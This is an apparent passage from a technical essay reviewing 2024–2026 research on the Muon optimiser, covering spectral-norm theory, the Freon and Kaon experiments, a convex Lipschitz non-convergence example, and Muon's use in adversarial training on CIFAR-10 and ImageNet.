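The case for the spectral norm rests on what a layer does. A layer turns its input x into Wx, and a change ΔW moves this output by at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. For a linear model with squared-error loss and inputs of length √d_in, Bernstein and Newhouse derive the bound

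L(W + ΔW) ≤ L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (d_in/(2d_out))‖ΔW‖²,

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the inner product, ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm, and d_in and d_out are the sizes of the input and output. The scaled spectral step minimises the right-hand side exactly. A deep network needs a more complicated bound.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced the Muon optimiser in *Muon* (2024). It applies the spectral step to a running average of gradients. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi, with a trillion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, among the language models trained with Muon.

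Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by matrix multiplication. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm and then applies a polynomial five times. Each time, a singular value s becomes

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

For diag(3, 1), the singular values start at 0.949 and 0.316 and end at about 0.75 and 1.13, so the weaker pattern gets the larger change. Very small singular values stay far below 1. According to *Phases of Muon* (2026), each iteration multiplies them by about 3.44, or roughly 480 over five iterations, so 0.0001 would reach only about 0.05.

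Engineers use Muon for the hidden weight matrices and usually Adam for everything else. Crawshaw and colleagues showed that this combination is also steepest descent, under a norm equal to the largest of the layers' norms. They then compared 36 variants, some with constrained (normalized) steps and others with penalised (scaled) steps, on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters.

The penalised variant MuonMax reached a validation loss of 3.791, clearly worse than the 3.604 of ordinary Muon with Adam. Momo, a cap on the step length, nearly eliminated the difference. The user supplies a lower bound on the loss, and Momo shortens any step that would take the straight-line approximation of the loss below that bound. With Momo, the constrained version reached 3.551 and the penalised one 3.576.

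The cap also made tuning easier. Ordinary Muon reached a loss below 3.65 at 25% of the learning rates tested, compared with 50% for capped MuonMax and 62.5% for capped Muon. On a model with 774 million parameters, capped MuonMax had the lowest loss of four methods, and its loss stayed between 3.13 and 3.24 while the learning rate varied by a factor of 10,000. The cap seems to be the main reason, since capped Muon was also very robust to the choice of learning rate.

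### Does the norm explain Muon's success?

*Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) argues that it does not. The paper first shows that, under any norm that depends only on singular values, a steepest step never gives a larger singular value of the gradient a smaller change. If it did, swapping the two changes would increase the gain without changing the norm. For the gradient diag(3, 1), the step diag(0.5, 1) gains 2.5, while the swapped step diag(1, 0.5) gains 3.5. If an optimiser that does give larger singular values smaller changes trains just as well, something other than the norm must be responsible.

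They built two optimisers to test this:

- **Freon** raises each singular value to the power 1 − 2c. Setting c = 0 gives gradient descent and c = 1/2 gives Muon. Above 1/2, the weakest patterns get the largest changes, so c = 3/4 turns diag(3, 1) into diag(0.58, 1).
- **Kaon** keeps U and V but replaces the singular values with pseudo-random numbers.

On GPT-2-scale models, Kaon closely matched Muon, and so did Freon with c around 2/3. Deleting the largest singular values performed better than gradient descent but worse than Muon.

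Kaon is weaker evidence than it looks. If the random numbers don't depend on the singular values they replace, the average step is a multiple of UVᵀ, which is Muon's step. Kaon is then Muon with added noise, and the experiment shows that training still works with that noise, not that the average shape of the spectrum is irrelevant. Freon is stronger evidence because it systematically favours the weak patterns. However, Muon's own polynomial reversed the order in the example above, so exact steepest descent never fully described the optimiser people use.

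Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's success to step sizes. Without mini-batch noise, a step of size α in direction −D lowers the loss by about

α⟨G, D⟩ − α²λ/2,

where λ is the curvature along D. The best α is ⟨G, D⟩/λ, and the loss then falls by ⟨G, D⟩²/(2λ). A direction with a smaller first-order gain can therefore win if the loss curves less along it. In a regression model with random features, gradient descent beat the spectral step when each used its best α at every iteration. But the best α for gradient descent swung wildly, while the one for the spectral step hardly changed, so an engineer could set it once and leave it. They concede that this model does not describe GPT-2 well. There, the best c kept changing from batch to batch.

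Other work suggests that the spectrum matters, at least in some settings. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that, when recovering matrices from measurements, gradient descent with steps rescaled to the same norm did not reproduce Muon's behaviour. Muon beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, on small language models but lost to it on a small vision transformer. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured which spectral profile lowered the loss most at saved points in training, and a fixed profile based on those measurements gave large improvements over Muon. These improvements are hard to reconcile with the claim that random spectra are as good as any.

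Proposed alternatives depart from Muon in opposite directions. *Muon^p* (2026) argues that flattening the spectrum completely is too extreme for some uses, and instead raises the singular values to a fractional power. This keeps their order, so the update is still a steepest step, under a norm between Frobenius and spectral. Freon's best setting on GPT-2 departs from Muon in the other direction. I would guess that the right spectrum depends on the task, but nobody has settled this.

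In the very long run, Muon's approximation can bring back the geometry of gradient descent. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied linear classifiers on linearly separable data, where the loss keeps falling towards zero and the weights settle into a limiting direction. Exact spectral steps favour the direction with the widest margin for a given spectral norm. For a single example diag(2, 1), that direction is diag(1, 1), while gradient descent ends up along diag(2, 1).

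Practical Muon also ends up along diag(2, 1). Programmers add a constant, usually 10⁻⁷, to the Frobenius norm before dividing by it. Once the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the division leaves a tiny matrix. Five iterations then multiply it by roughly 480 without equalising its singular values, so the step is proportional to the gradient. By that estimate, the gradient's norm must fall well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this to happen, which language-model training presumably never reaches. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral direction by slowly increasing the number of iterations during training.

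### A function on which Muon gets stuck

Parshakova and colleagues raise a different problem. Much of the theory behind training optimisers assumes a convex loss with a limited slope, called convex Lipschitz, which may have kinks. They prove that Muon can fail to converge on such losses, with an example that depends on only two diagonal weights, a and b:

f = c|a + b| + |a − b|, with c between 0 and 1.

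The loss has its minimum, 0, when both weights are zero. Let c = 1/2 and start at a = 1, b = 0.5, where the loss is 1.25. The gradient is (1.5, −0.5). On diagonal matrices Muon without momentum is sign descent, so it lowers a and raises b by the same amount. With steps of 0.1, the weights move to (0.9, 0.6), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.8), then alternate between the last two points. The sum a + b stays at 1.5, so the loss cannot fall below 0.75. A sign attack climbing −f would get stuck in the same way.

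Without momentum, this happens from almost every starting point, no matter how the step sizes depend on past gradients. A similar result covers momentum below 1/2. For the values used in practice, typically 0.95, Parshakova and colleagues prove failure only for non-increasing step sizes fixed in advance. If those step sizes shrink to zero, the proof also requires a special starting point.

Parshakova and colleagues can repair Muon in theory with error feedback, which stores the part of each update that the spectral step discards and adds it back later. In practice, the repair made training worse. On CIFAR-10, the validation loss was 0.265 for MuonMax and 0.388 with error feedback. On a language model with 206 million parameters, the corresponding losses were 3.27 and 3.43, and plain Muon reached 3.01. They conclude that convex Lipschitz theory is unsuitable for understanding Muon, and that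 smoothness of the loss is a more plausible explanation. Muon can still be explained as steepest descent, but the explanation needs an assumption about how fast the gradient changes.

### Muon in adversarial training

The two applications meet in the May 2026 study by Yan and colleagues, who used Auto-PGD to perturb the images and Muon to update the weights. Their theoretical claim concerns the spectral norm of each layer. The product of these norms limits how much a simple feedforward network can magnify a perturbation. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, Muon's update is

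W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ.

Each update adds at most η to the spectral norm of W, so this norm never exceeds the larger of its starting value and about 1/λ.

With their λ of 0.0005, this bound is 2,000 per layer. Two such layers could magnify a perturbation four million times, so the bound gives almost no information about robustness. It is also not specific to Muon, since a gradient divided by its Frobenius norm also has a spectral norm of at most 1. Yan and colleagues call the bound a structural property, not a tight certificate.

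The experiments used five architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ten-step attacks. The checkpoint that was most robust in the max norm was kept. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 after training on max-norm attacks alone.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% |
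| ViT-B | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% |

Muon beat AdamW in every comparison, and by a wide margin on the two vision transformers, where AdamW nearly failed to train. It beat SGD only on the wide convolutional networks. SGD's accuracy fell as those networks grew, although larger networks usually become more robust under adversarial training. SGD's settings may have suited these networks badly, which would exaggerate Muon's lead.

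Muon did not prevent robustness from decaying late in training. The WideResNet-34-20 trained on both max-norm and l1 attacks fell from 47.68% l1 accuracy at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the end. On the ViT-B in the table, max-norm accuracy dropped from 30.36% to 19.93%.

Yan and colleagues also tried SAM, which perturbs the weights during training to find flatter regions of the loss. On the WideResNet-34-10, SAM and Muon gave similar results after max-norm training, at 46.08% and 46.71%. After training on max-norm and l1 attacks together, the network trained with SAM withstood all the attacks on 40.64% of images, compared with 37.89% for Muon. SAM needs an extra gradient computation per update, and one of its runs took 12% longer.

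SGD did best on ImageNet. On 2,000 test images under max-norm attack, a ResNet-50 trained on max-norm and l1 attacks had 22.22% accuracy with SGD, 19.04% with Muon and 7.62% with AdamW. SGD worked with an initial learning rate of 1.0, while Muon and AdamW needed 0.0001. Yan and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale.
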